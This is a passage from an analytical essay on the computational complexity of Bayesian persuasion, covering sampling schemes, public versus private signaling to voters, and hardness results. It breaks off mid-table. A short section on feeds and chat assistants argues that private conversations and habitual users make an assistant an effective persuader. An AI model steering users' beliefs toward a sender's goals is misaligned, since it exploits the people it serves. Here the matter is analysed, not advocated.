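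The formula gives a number of samples that is enough for every prior and every set of payoffs, so a particular sender may need far fewer. If G of the prosecutor's ten sampled defendants are guilty, the solution convicts 2G of the ten, or all ten if G is above five. Averaged over samples, the conviction rate is 58.8 percent, compared with 60 percent at the optimum. He therefore loses 1.2 percentage points with ten samples, while the formula requires 45 million samples to guarantee a loss below ten points. With a hundred samples, his loss is close to zero. This problem is unusually simple, so it doesn't show how many samples a platform would need, but it shows that the formula can greatly overstate the number needed.

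### Receivers who won't accept a small loss

The guarantee assumes that the receiver follows recommendations that may be up to ε worse than its best action. The linear program uses this allowance wherever it helps the sender, so a receiver who accepts only the best action may ignore the advice altogether, as a strict judge does when the prosecutor flags too many innocent defendants. The sender can then lose much more than ε.

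The sender can avoid this risk by setting the allowance to zero in the linear program, as in the prosecutor's ten cases. The scheme is then exactly persuasive for any sample size. But the sender is still subject to Dughmi and Xu's limit on senders who know the prior only through samples.

In their example, a city wants a commuter to walk to work. On a sunny day, walking is worth 1 to the commuter and driving is worth 0. On a rainy day, driving is worth 1 and walking is worth 1 − δ, where δ is small. The city gets 1 if the commuter walks and 0 otherwise. If it always rains, an exactly persuasive scheme must always recommend driving, and the city gets 0. If the sun shines with probability 2δ/(1 + 2δ), a commuter who knows only this probability prefers to walk, so the city can always recommend walking and get 1.

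A city that learns about the climate only from samples can't recommend walking until it has evidence of sun. Suppose δ is 0.001, so that about one day in 500 is sunny. A sample of 100 days, including the current one, contains no sunny day 82 percent of the time. The sampling scheme with no allowance then recommends driving, so the city's expected payoff is about 0.18 instead of 1. With 1,000 days, the payoff is about 0.86. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, for any number of samples there is a climate in which the city gets almost nothing.

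In this example the city loses only because the commuter won't accept even a tiny loss. Walking in the rain lowers the commuter's payoff by only 0.001, so if the commuter ignores losses that small, the city can recommend walking every day without any samples.

Dughmi and Xu prove a similar limit for a sender that insists on the exact optimum but accepts approximate persuasiveness. Their example has three states, with a different action best for the receiver in each, and a sender that always wants the third action. If the third state has a tiny probability δ, the sender must sometimes recommend the third action in the second state to reach its optimum, but if the third state never occurs, it must never do so. Telling the two priors apart takes on the order of 1/δ samples. But the sender's optimum is only 3δ, so it loses very little by not trying to reach it, and the first limit matters much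 more in practice.

A sender can often make an ε-persuasive scheme exactly persuasive by sometimes giving honest recommendations. With a small probability t, it recommends the action that is best for the receiver in the true state. Otherwise, it follows the original scheme. The receiver can't tell which of the two produced a recommendation, so the gain from following honest recommendations offsets the small loss from following the others.

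To see how large t has to be, suppose the sender always gave honest advice. For each pair of actions i and j, take the receiver's gain from i over j, counted only in states where the sender recommends i and averaged over the prior. Let m be the smallest of these numbers. Honest advice then adds at least tm to the case for following any recommendation, and the ε-persuasive scheme subtracts at most (1 − t)ε. The mixture is persuasive if the first is at least as large as the second, which holds for

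$$t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + m}.$$

The prosecutor who flags half of the innocent defendants meets the exact requirement only if the innocent people he flags don't outnumber the guilty ones, so 0.35(1 − t) can be at most 0.3. The smallest such t is 1/7, which lowers the conviction rate from 65 to 60 percent, the exact optimum.

Zu, Iyer and Xu proved a general lemma of this kind that holds, roughly, when no state is too rare and every action is clearly best under some belief. The walking example is consistent with the lemma because it violates these conditions. If it always rains, walking is never best, so honest advice can't persuade anyone to walk. If the sun occasionally shines, m shrinks toward zero along with δ. For any fixed m, the sender can choose an ε well below it, and a finite number of samples is enough.

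The guarantee does require many more samples. If each of ten actions is best a tenth of the time, by a margin of 0.5, then m is 0.05. Keeping t at 10 percent requires an ε of about 0.0056, and the formula for K gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples. But exact persuasiveness matters only if receivers notice and reject advice that lowers their payoff by half a percent of a unit.

### Marking each stock separately

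When the actions are independent and identically distributed, a much simpler scheme is exactly persuasive and needs no samples. Dughmi and Xu's exact polynomial-time method also works in this case, but their simple scheme shows that a sender may need little computation to do reasonably well.

The sender marks each action HIGH or LOW. The chance of a HIGH mark depends only on that action's own type, and the sender chooses these chances by solving a linear program with two unknowns per type. The program maximizes the sender's payoff from a HIGH action, while requiring that each action be HIGH with probability 1/n overall and that a HIGH action be at least as good for the receiver as a LOW one. The receiver picks a HIGH action if there is one.

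The value of this program is at least as high as the sender's true optimum, because the program ignores the requirement that the sender recommend exactly one action in every state. The sender gets that value whenever at least one action is HIGH, which happens with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n \;\ge\; 1-\tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

If payoffs are nonnegative, the sender therefore gets at least 63 percent of its optimum.

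In the two-stock example, the adviser can mark every moderate stock HIGH and mark each low or high stock HIGH with probability 1/4. Each stock is then HIGH half the time, and two-thirds of HIGH stocks are moderate. At least one stock is HIGH with probability 3/4, so the investor buys a moderate stock with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. That is 90 percent of the adviser's optimum of 5/9.

The investor doesn't benefit from the adviser's loss. A HIGH stock is worth 1 + 2δ/3 on average and a LOW one is worth 1, so the investor expects 1 + δ/2, slightly less than the 1 + 5δ/9 expected under the optimal scheme. Premise 4 fails here, as does premise 3.

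Dughmi and Xu point out that several advisers who each see only one stock can run this scheme together without coordinating. They leave open whether a similar scheme works when the stocks have different distributions.

### One message for many receivers

Public messages are harder to approximate, and sampling states no longer keeps the linear program small. A public message recommends an action to every receiver at once, so with 1,000 voters and two candidates there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of recommendations. The program needs variables for each combination, even if there are only a few states.

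Castiglioni and colleagues sample from beliefs instead. A public scheme amounts to a list of shared posteriors whose weighted average is the prior. The method takes one posterior from the optimal scheme, draws k states from it and uses their frequencies as a new belief. If the state "rain" comes up in 30 of 100 draws, the new belief gives it probability 0.3. Averaged over all possible draws, these new beliefs equal the original posterior, so the sender can replace that posterior with them and the scheme will still average to the prior.

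If k is large enough, then with high probability every action is worth nearly the same to every receiver under the new belief as under the original posterior, so an action that was best before is still within ε of the best. The chance of a large error for any one receiver shrinks exponentially with k, so k only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of receivers and actions.

The sender doesn't know the optimal posteriors, but it can list every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k. For each one, it finds the actions within ε of the best for every receiver and picks the combination it likes most. A linear program then finds the weights. This works only if the sender's own payoff function is simple enough for it to pick a good combination quickly. If it can pick the best one, it gets at least a share 1 − η of its optimum with an ε-persuasive scheme, where

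$$k = \frac{32}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4 \times \text{receivers} \times \text{actions}}{\eta}\right).$$

In the election with three voters and three states, k = 2 is enough to reach the sender's optimal scheme. Six beliefs have probabilities that are all multiples of 1/2, and three of them split the probability evenly between two states. Those three are the posteriors after "not A", "not B" and "not C", the signals the optimal scheme sends.

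For the general guarantee, k is about 36,000 with 1,000 voters, two candidates, and ε and η both at 0.1. Each candidate belief over d states corresponds to one way of distributing k draws among them, so there are "k + d − 1 choose k" candidate beliefs. For 1,000 states that is about 10¹⁹⁹⁵, and it would still be about 10¹⁴⁴ if k were only 100. With ten states and the full k, there are about 3 × 10³⁵. The running time is quasi-polynomial because k grows only logarithmically, but the exponent also includes 1/ε², which makes the method unusable.

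An earlier method has the same problem. *Signaling in Quasipolynomial Time* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2014) considers a public message to a fixed number of players whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. Its method lists the players' possible strategies instead of their beliefs. Every equilibrium is close to an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomizes evenly over a short list of strategies, possibly with repeats. For each combination of these mixtures, the beliefs that make it an approximate equilibrium satisfy a small set of linear inequalities, so a linear program can divide the prior among the combinations. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. But with two players, ten strategies each and ε = 0.1, each list has about 12,000 entries, which allows more than 10³¹ mixtures per player.

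The lower bounds that match these methods hold only for very small errors, so a sender who can exploit mistakes as large as ε = 0.1 might still find a fast method.

The problem is easier if the sender can also accept losing a few voters. Castiglioni and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a belief that wins almost as many voters as possible, if voters tolerate a loss of ε. In the sampling argument, k has to grow with the size of the electorate if the sender must keep every voter, but it can stay constant if a fixed share may drop out. The number of candidate beliefs then grows as a fixed power of the number of states. By the standard bound on sampling error, though, keeping 90 percent of the voters at ε = 0.1 requires a k of about 460. The polynomial therefore has a degree in the hundreds, and the method is no more practical than the quasi-polynomial one.

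Whether losing a few voters matters much to the sender depends on how its payoff responds to small shortfalls. In the hard elections that Castiglioni and colleagues construct, the sender's candidate needs the votes of several huge blocs plus m others, where m grows with the size of the logic puzzle. Under the prior, every voter in the blocs is indifferent between the two candidates, so with ties broken in the sender's favor, the sender wins all of their votes by revealing nothing. The only difficulty is getting the other m votes. At m = 10, the candidate needs more than 10⁵⁰ votes and falls at most ten short if the sender reveals nothing.

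The sender would lose almost nothing by staying silent in these elections if its payoff were the number of votes. It loses everything only because a candidate who falls one vote short gets the same payoff as one with no votes. So the strongest support for premise 3 comes from senders that start just below an exact threshold and need one public message to push a large group past it.

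## Which settings are easy, and can the sender choose them?

In the hard elections, the sender has to tell everyone the same thing, which a platform seldom has to do. A platform shows each user a separate page, can ask users what they want, and decides which options they see and under what names. Each of these freedoms can turn a hard signaling problem into an easy one. Premise 1 is therefore useful only if it holds in the setting the sender picks.

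### One receiver who can't tell the options apart

The problem is easiest when there are few states and actions, because Dughmi and Xu's linear program is then small. For a shop that sorts its customers' situations into 50 kinds and sells 20 products, the program has 1,000 unknowns and 380 persuasiveness constraints, which a laptop can handle easily. If the receiver only has to say yes or no, sorting the states is enough to solve the problem. The sender recommends "yes" in every state where the receiver would want it, then adds other states, starting with those where the sender gains most per unit of the receiver's loss, until the receiver is indifferent.

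Long lists of options are also easy if the options are independent and identically distributed. Dughmi and Xu's exact method for this case borrows from auction design. An auction's allocation rule uses every bidder's type to decide who gets the item, and a signaling scheme uses every option's type to decide which option to recommend. A short table of each type's chance of winning summarizes either rule. When the bidders are identical, it is easy to check whether some rule produces a given table. The winner can't come from a group of types more often than that group is present, which is the kind of limit behind the adviser's 5/9 in the two-stock example. Sorting the types by their chance of winning leaves one check per type.

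The comparison fails when options have different distributions, because a receiver also cares about the options the sender did not recommend. If the options are identically distributed, the average value of those not recommended follows by subtraction.

*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* extends the easy case to any problem in which every ordering of the options is equally likely. The receiver then follows a recommendation if the recommended option is worth at least as much as a random pick. The optimal scheme scores each option by the sender's payoff plus a fixed weight times the receiver's payoff, and recommends the option with the highest score.

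For example, a retailer sells three products in random order. One pays the retailer 1 and the shopper nothing, one pays the shopper 1 and the retailer nothing, and the third is worthless to both. A random pick gives each of them 1/3. With a weight of 1, the first two products tie, and the retailer recommends its own favorite two times in three and the shopper's favorite otherwise. The shopper still gets 1/3, so following the advice is as good as ignoring it, and the retailer gets 2/3. (The paper gives the retailer's optimum as 1/3, but silence already achieves that, so this looks like a slip.)

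This easy case includes options with different distributions, as long as the receiver doesn't know which option has which distribution. Dughmi and Xu's #P-hard problem therefore becomes solvable in polynomial time if the sender shuffles the options and hides their names, as a travel site does when it sells a room without naming the hotel.

Shuffling never lowers the sender's optimum. Any advice that was persuasive before the shuffle gave the receiver at least as much as the option with the best average. After the shuffle, a receiver who ignores the advice gets only the average over all options, so the old advice is still persuasive. But the receiver can lose. A shopper who could recognize the three products would pick her favorite and get 1, instead of the 1/3 she gets after the shuffle. Persuasion is guaranteed to leave a receiver no worse off than silence would, given what she knows beforehand,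 but here the sender controls what she knows beforehand.

A sender can also simplify a complicated state by handling it in pieces. In *Persuasion by Parts*, Jia, Wang and Xu (2026) study a receiver who says yes or no to something whose value is the sum of independent parts, when the sender sends a separate message about each part. For explicitly listed distributions, their polynomial-time construction gets a "yes" with probability at least V²/144, where V is the probability that a sender who sees all the parts together could achieve. This guarantee is weak, only 0.4 percent when V is 3/4. In their two-part example, though, separate messages get a "yes" with probability 3/5, compared with 3/4 for joint messages.

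### A separate message for each receiver

Suppose that each receiver cares only about the state and their own action, and that the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, such as total sales. With private messages, the problem splits into a separate persuasion problem for each receiver. Solving it for ten million customers then takes ten million times as long as solving it for one, which a large platform can manage.

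Elections don't split this way, because a vote only helps the sender if enough other people vote the same way. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters*, nevertheless find the optimal private scheme in polynomial time. A voter's willingness to follow a recommendation depends only on how often the sender makes it in each state. The sender can therefore choose these probabilities separately for each voter and then coordinate the messages so that the votes coincide. If the candidate needs k votes, the highest chance of winning in a given state is

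$$\min\left\{1,\ \min_{0\le m<k}\frac{q_m}{k-m}\right\},$$

where q_m adds up the recommendation probabilities of all voters except the m with the highest ones. Even if those m voters always support the candidate, the others must supply k − m votes. They supply q_m on average, so they can't reach k − m more than q_m/(k − m) of the time.

These conditions are linear, so a linear program can choose the probabilities. Its largest set of variables has one for each combination of state, voter and number m. With ten states, 1,000 voters and a simple majority, that set has about 5 million variables, which is large but feasible. With a million voters it would have 5 × 10¹², so the sender would have to group voters with the same preferences. Castiglioni and colleagues also solve private persuasion for plurality elections with many candidates, but with a public message even a rough approximation is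 intractable.

Suppose every action of every receiver has a weight, which may be negative. The sender's private problem is solvable in polynomial time exactly when a polynomial-time algorithm can find the combination of actions that maximizes the sender's payoff plus the total weight. This is simple when receivers have two actions and the sender's payoff depends only on how many say yes. For each possible number j, the sender picks the j receivers whose "yes" adds most to the total weight, then chooses the best of these combinations.

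The condition fails for some objectives with diminishing returns, where each additional buyer is worth less to the sender the more buyers there already are. Finding the optimum is then NP-hard, even with two states. But the sender can get at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63 percent, by drawing each receiver's message independently once it knows the state. No polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P = NP. So Premise 1 holds here, but the sender loses at most 37 percent of the optimum.

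### Three voters whose votes the sender needs

In the three-voter example from *Persuading Voters*, a public message always wins the two votes the sender needs. The outcome changes if the sender needs all three.

With the same payoffs (1 for supporting the candidate in one's own state, −1 in the other two, −1/4 for supporting the rival), a voter who gives their own state probability p supports the candidate if p − (1 − p) ≥ −1/4, which means p ≥ 3/8. A public message leaves all three voters with the same belief, in which the probabilities of the three states add up to 1. Winning every vote would require them to add up to at least 9/8, so no public message can do it, however much computing power the sender has.

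With private messages, the sender can win with probability 5/6. In each state, with that probability, it tells all three voters to support the candidate. Otherwise, it tells only the voter who likes the candidate in that state to do so, and tells the other two to vote for the rival.

Voter 1 always hears "support the candidate" in state A, and hears it with probability 5/6 in states B and C. The total probability of hearing it is

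$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac56+\tfrac56\right)=\tfrac89,$$

and state A accounts for 1/3 of that 8/9, which is 3/8. Voter 1 is just willing to follow, and so are the others by symmetry. When all three hear "support the candidate", the three states are equally likely, and none of them would support the candidate if they knew this. Each does so because they might be the only one who heard it, in which case the candidate is right for them.

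No private scheme does better. The sender wins only if voter 1 supports the candidate, and the 3/8 condition means that the probabilities of recommending the candidate to voter 1 in states B and C add up to at most 5/3. The sender's chances of winning in B and C therefore also add up to at most 5/3. The same holds for the other two pairs of states, so the three chances add up to at most 5/2 and average at most 5/6.

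Each voter's expected payoff is −1/4 under this scheme, the same as if the sender revealed nothing, and 1/6 under full disclosure. Voters in this model care only about their own vote, so these figures leave out any harm from electing the wrong candidate.

If all three voters compare messages, their information becomes public and the sender can't win. If only voters 1 and 2 compare theirs, the sender can tell that pair to support the candidate whenever the state is A or B, and with probability 2/3 when it is C. After hearing this message, the pair gives A and B probability 3/8 each. Voter 3 gets the same private message as before. The sender then wins with probability 5/6 in A and B and 2/3 in C, an average of 7/9. By the same kind of argument, it can't do better.

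| How the voters get and use messages | Sender's best chance of winning all three votes |
|---|---|
| One public message | 0 |
| Separate messages, and all three voters compare | 0 |
| Separate messages, and voters 1 and 2 compare | 7/9 |
| Separate messages, and nobody compares | 5/6 |
| One public message, and voters decide beforehand whether to follow the advice | 5/6 |

In the last row, the sender needs less from receivers. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, considers people who either follow all of a recommendation system's advice or ignore it. They follow it if this beats acting on the prior, and they don't reconsider after each message. The sender can then recommend openly what it told the voters privately. If the sender publicly called on all three voters to support the candidate, a voter who reconsidered would expect 1/12 less from complying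 than from voting for the rival. These voters comply because their gains in the cases where the sender gives up make up for this loss. For such receivers, Xu proves that the public problem is solvable in polynomial time under essentially the same condition on the sender's objective as the private one.

### Public messages about a few states

Xu notes that a sender might be limited to public messages because separate messages may cost too much, receivers may share them, or telling people different things may seem unfair. Even then, the sender's problem is tractable if the number of states is fixed. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each of n receivers with two actions has one threshold at which they switch. The thresholds divide the range of beliefs into at most n + 1 intervals. Everyone's action stays the same within an interval, so the sender needs at most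 one message for each. With 1,000 receivers, the sender has to consider at most 1,001 combinations of actions instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

With three states, beliefs form a triangle, and each receiver is indifferent along a line across it. A thousand lines cut the triangle into at most 500,501 regions, and a linear program can then find the best way to divide the prior among them, whatever the sender's objective. (The proof assumes the lines don't align in certain coincidental ways.) With ten states there can be about 3 × 10²¹ regions, so in practice the method only works for a handful of states. A sender who faces more could merge similar states into a few categories and compute an optimum for those, but this discards detail, and Xu gives no bound on the resulting loss.

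With two states and diminishing returns, the public optimum is thus easier to compute than the private one, but the private optimum is always at least as good for the sender. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), also by Dughmi and Xu, treats a public scheme as a private one that sends everyone the same message. A sender with private channels can therefore use the best public scheme if the private problem is too hard to solve.

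### Asking receivers what they want

When the sender doesn't know the receiver's preferences, each message has to recommend an action to every possible type of receiver at once. With ten types and five actions, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of recommendations. This is the source of the hardness from hidden types. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) shows that the sender can remove this hardness by asking the receiver to report a type. The sender first publishes a menu with one signaling scheme per type, then uses the scheme for the type the receiver reports. Each scheme needs only one message per action, so the menu in this example has 50 messages, and a linear program of polynomial size finds the best menu.

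The program has to make honest reporting worthwhile, which limits the sender. Suppose half the judges are lenient and convict when guilt is at least 50 percent likely, and the other half are strict and require 75 percent. If the prosecutor knew each judge's type, he would give lenient judges the test with a 60 percent conviction rate and strict judges one that flags every guilty defendant and one in seven innocent ones, for a 40 percent conviction rate. But a lenient judge is right 70 percent of the time with the first test and 90 percent with the second, so she would claim to be strict. The prosecutor's best menu gives both types the strict test, and his conviction rate is 40 percent.

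This requires more of receivers than following advice does. They must know their own type and believe that the sender will keep to the menu. They must also work out what each scheme would be worth to them, including the option of claiming another type and then disobeying that type's recommendations. A judge who states her standards without thinking about how the prosecutor will use them gets the test designed for her. If all judges do this, the prosecutor gets convictions 50 percent of the time instead of 40. When receivers are naively honest, the sender avoids the computational problem and doesn't have to give anything up to reward honesty. The same is true when data reveal the receiver's type without the sender having to ask.

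The same approach works with private messages to many receivers who have two actions each and don't affect one another. Castiglioni and colleagues compute the optimum when the sender cares only about how many receivers say yes, or when each additional yes is worth more than the last. With diminishing returns, they again get within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

### Receivers who overhear one another

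The sender's plan fails if all three voters share their messages, but partial overlap need not hurt the sender. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can do as well as with fully private messages whenever no receiver sees everything that another receiver sees.

The proof uses encryption. Suppose voter 1 reads newspapers X and Y, voter 2 reads Y and Z, and voter 3 reads X and Z. To reach voter 1 alone, the sender prints a random 0 or 1 in X. In Y it prints the same digit to mean "support the candidate" or the other digit to mean "vote for the rival". Voter 1 compares the two, while voters 2 and 3 each see only one random digit. With separate digits for each voter, the sender wins five times in six without any private channels. By the same method, 23 channels are enough to send private messages to a million receivers, if each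 sees a different set of 11.

The condition also often holds on a social network, for instance when four or more people form a ring and each is friends with their two neighbors. But this assumes that friends see one another's messages and don't pass on everything they learn. It also assumes that they decode the messages, which few newspaper readers would do. Overlap probably hurts real senders more than the theorem implies.

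Encryption can't help when one receiver sees everything another sees, as a supervisor might. Zabarnyi gives an example with three managers and a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Manager 1 buys if the chance that the product is good is at least 1/2, managers 2 and 3 require 2/3, and the supplier needs two buyers. With private messages, the supplier tells manager 1 nothing. It recommends a good product to both of the other managers and a bad one to only one of them, chosen at random, and it always gets two buyers. If manager 1 sees the other two managers' messages, a single recommendation reveals to manager 1 that the product is bad, and the supplier's best chance of getting two buyers falls to 5/6. If manager 2 also sees manager 3's messages, that chance falls to 3/4.

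These networks are forests, meaning each manager has at most one immediate supervisor. Zabarnyi's November 2026 paper gives polynomial-time methods for forests with two states and two actions if the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers or depends only on how many say yes. In a forest, a supervisor's beliefs only need to vary at least as much as each subordinate's, in a precise sense that linear constraints can express. The problem becomes hard again if managers can answer to several supervisors who don't see one another's information. Zabarnyi shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can then get within any given error ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε, even with two states and a payoff that depends only on how many receivers say yes.

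### Receivers who affect one another, and short messages

Drivers who choose where to work, or video makers who choose a theme, compete with everyone who makes the same choice. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) studies a platform that knows more about demand than these workers do and wants to minimize their total cost.

In their example, two drivers choose among three roads. One of the first two roads is clear and the other is jammed, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. The clear road costs nothing if one driver takes it and 1 each if both do, the jammed road costs 2, and the third road always costs slightly less than 1.2. If both drivers know which road is clear, both take it, and the total cost is 2. The total is also 2 if the platform tells them nothing. The best public message lowers it to about 1.6. But if the platform tells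 only one driver which road is clear, that driver takes it and the other takes the third road, for a total of about 1.2.

Zhou and colleagues show how to compute the best public and private messaging schemes in polynomial time when the number of areas or roads is fixed. When the number is not fixed, they prove that closely approximating the best public scheme is NP-hard. How hard the private problem is remains an open question. As in the traffic problem of Bhaskar and colleagues, hardness here would hurt the receivers.

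Limiting the number of different messages also makes the sender's problem harder. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* reports that getting within any constant factor of the optimum is then NP-hard in general. When every ordering of the options is equally likely, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for many common distributions, and a sender with k messages for n options keeps at least k/n of what it could get without the limit, and sometimes all of it. In the shuffled three-product example, a retailer who can only recommend the product in position one or two still gets 2/3, by recommending its own favorite if it is in either position and the shopper's favorite otherwise. The limit only matters for very short messages, such as a green or red label, since 20 bits can name any of a million products.

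### Feeds and chat assistants

A personalized feed is close to the easiest case with many receivers. The platform sends each user a separate page, and it often wants something that adds up over users, such as time spent or purchases. When it does, the problem splits into a separate problem for each user. If the platform or an advertiser wants to win an election, only the number of votes matters, and the private voting method applies. The problem for a single user can still be hard when there are many recognizable options. Computing the exact optimum's value is then #P-hard, but the sampling scheme gets close to it.

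Chat assistants have even more of these advantages. Their conversations are private by default, and their messages are long enough to recommend any action. Users describe their situation and goals without being offered a menu, so they are more like the naive judge than like a receiver who calculates whether to be honest. People who rely on an assistant out of habit, without reconsidering each answer, resemble the software users in Xu's model.

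The main counter-case that could apply to both feeds and assistants is sharing. People forward posts, take screenshots of answers and compare prices, and *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni and colleagues) says that receivers frequently share private information in practice. If enough users compared what they were told, the sender would in effect be sending something close to a public message. None of these papers measures how often users of feeds or assistants do this. In the three-voter example, if two voters compare notes, the sender's chance of success falls only from 5/6 to 7/9, so occasional sharing may not be enough to protect them. When sharing does protect the voters in that example, it does so by giving them more information, so a sender with unlimited computing power would also fail.

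Competition among receivers matters mostly on the supply side of a platform, among drivers, sellers and video makers. It can also matter among ordinary users, for instance if an assistant sends everyone to the same quiet beach. Sending separate messages helps the sender in that case too, as it did with the two drivers.

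## Does worst-case hardness say anything about typical cases?

Some senders can't move to an easier setting. A health ministry that has to issue one announcement to millions of people faces the public signaling problem, which is hard in the worst case. This hardness limits the ministry only if the cases it encounters are among the hard ones, as premise 2 assumes.

A worst-case hardness theorem doesn't establish that typical cases are hard, because different fast methods may fail on different inputs, and those failures may be so rare that no sender ever encounters one.

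### From hard puzzles to hard signaling problems

Most hardness proofs for signaling translate every instance of a known hard problem, such as a logic puzzle, into a signaling problem whose solution reveals the answer to the puzzle. The translation is often much longer than the original. Suppose a puzzle takes 1,000 bits to write down and its translation takes 1,000,000. There are at most 2^1,000 such puzzles, but there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. Even if every puzzle were hard, the proof would identify at most one string in 2^999,000 as a hard signaling problem.

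*Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012) gives a general version of this calculation. Suppose every fast method for some NP problem errs on at least f(n) of the inputs up to length n. Then every fast method also errs often on any problem proved NP-hard by a one-to-one translation, but the guaranteed number of errors falls from f(n) to f(n^c), where c may be much smaller than 1. The paper suggests that there are probably NP problems on which every fast method is wrong about half the time. If c = 1/2, that would guarantee errors on only about 2^1,000 of the 2^1,000,000 million-bit inputs.

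This doesn't show that hard signaling problems are rare in practice. Random strings of bits don't resemble markets or electorates, and the proofs don't establish whether hard instances are common among the problems that senders face.

They also don't show how hard the problem is at any particular size. Rubinstein's lower bound for a zero-sum game with N strategies is roughly N to the power log N, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent. If the exponent were a tenth of log₂ N, the bound for a game with 1,000 strategies would be only about 1,000 steps. Constants can also hurt the sender. The sampling method for a single receiver runs in polynomial time but can still require billions of samples.

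### Hidden cliques

The results that depend on the planted clique conjecture differ because the conjecture is about random instances. Dughmi starts with a random network of n nodes and plants 3n/k cliques of k nodes each, which together contain about 95 percent of the nodes. This network determines every payoff in his game between an attacker and a defender.

Counting links shows why the cliques are hard to find when k is much smaller than √n. The original random links give each node about n/2 neighbors, give or take about √n/2, and membership in a clique adds about k/2. Members therefore stand out when k is much larger than √n, but when k is much smaller, the extra links are hard to distinguish from random variation. Cleverer methods exist, but Dughmi reports that researchers have ruled out several families of them for cliques this small.

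Planting more cliques doesn't make any one of them easier to find. If a network contains one planted clique, anyone can plant many more at random, making the original indistinguishable from the rest. A method that finds a tenth of the cliques would therefore find the original about a tenth of the time, which the planted clique conjecture rules out.

If the conjecture is true, every fast method fails on most networks of this kind, and the sender loses a lot. The attacker gets about 0.5 if the sender says nothing, because about half of all pairs of nodes are linked, and at least 0.8 if the sender announces which clique contains the state node. Dughmi's procedure recovers cliques from any scheme that does noticeably better than 0.5, so fast methods can't do much better than silence. Premises 1, 2 and 3 all hold for typical instances of this distribution.

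Real persuasion problems probably don't look like this. The payoffs would have to resemble coin flips everywhere except inside hidden groups, and only the payoffs could reveal who belongs to which group. Real groups can usually be identified in other ways. Customers who want the same products often share an age, a neighborhood or a purchase history, and a platform with that data can find the groups without searching for cliques. Real groups may be harder to find in one respect, because their members are seldom all linked to one another. Dughmi uses the distribution as a source of hardness, not as a description of any real network.

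The hardness argument also depends on the network being large. A random network of 1,000 nodes contains about 3 × 10¹¹ cliques, which a computer could list in a day or so, and it rarely has one with more than 15 nodes. A planted clique of 20 would therefore be easy to spot. A random network of a million nodes contains about 10⁴⁷ cliques, far too many to list. But Dughmi's proof, as written, requires planted cliques of at least 150 nodes, which is less than √n only in networks of more than 22,500 nodes.

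Bhaskar and colleagues use the same kind of network for their result about fixed errors. For a network of n nodes, their game gives the second player more than n to the power 300,000 strategies. With ten nodes, that number has more than 300,000 digits, so nobody could write the game down. Their proof shows that finding a scheme worth 0.97 is hard when the optimum is at least 0.99, so it doesn't rule out fast methods that lose a few percent. They probably chose these constants because they were convenient for the proof. Much smaller games may be hard too, but the theorem doesn't show that.

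The hardness in Dughmi's game also depends on both players hearing the same message. If the sender can tell the attacker the state and the defender nothing, the attacker picks a random node linked to the state node and almost always scores, so the payoff is close to 1. Dughmi cites work by Peski showing that such one-sided disclosure is best for the favored player in zero-sum games.

### Elections as a test of the same hope

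Researchers have tested premise 2 most thoroughly for elections. Under any voting rule that allows at least three different winners and isn't a dictatorship, voters can sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that computational hardness would keep voters honest anyway.

Their approach requires many candidates. With four candidates there are only 24 possible ballots, and a voter who knows how everyone else voted can try them all. To find hardness that doesn't depend on having many candidates, Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, studied coalitions whose members' votes have different weights. Under four common rules, it is NP-complete to decide whether such a coalition can make its candidate win, even with three or four candidates. Their proofs reduce from PARTITION,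 the problem of deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Under three of the four rules, however, the coalition can easily work out how to stop a particular candidate from winning.

Other researchers then asked how often lying pays. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, assumed that every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If a random voter replaces her true ranking with a random one, she gains with a probability of at least a constant times 1/n, where n is the number of voters. This holds for any rule that treats the candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended this to q candidates, where q is at least four. They proved that some voter can gain by lying with probability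 at least

$$\frac{d^2}{10^4\,n^3\,q^{30}},$$

where d measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship and is at most 1. They concluded that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

Complexity theorists would not call this probability negligible, because it shrinks only polynomially. But with 1,000 voters and four candidates, the formula gives a lower bound of less than 10⁻³¹. The true probability may be far higher, but we learn as little about real elections from this theorem as from the hardness results.

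Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why hardness might still protect elections. Real votes are not uniformly random, the theorem for four or more candidates covers only rules that treat all candidates alike, and perhaps only a few voters can find a profitable lie efficiently. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) addresses the second reason, but the other two remain.

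### Walsh's experiments

Toby Walsh studied this question by generating elections and timing an algorithm on them. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) examines the rule used to elect Ireland's president and Australia's House of Representatives. Voters rank the candidates, and in each round the candidate with the fewest first places drops out and their votes pass to the next name on each ballot. Manipulating this rule is NP-hard even for a single voter, and the best earlier method for that case had a worst-case running time that grows like 1.62 to the power m, where m is the number of candidates.

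Walsh improved this method and tested it on 1,000 elections for each combination of candidate and voter numbers, up to 128 of each. The table shows the average number of search steps when there are as many voters as candidates and every ranking is equally likely.

| Candidates (and voters) | 1.62 to the power m | Earlier method | Walsh's method |
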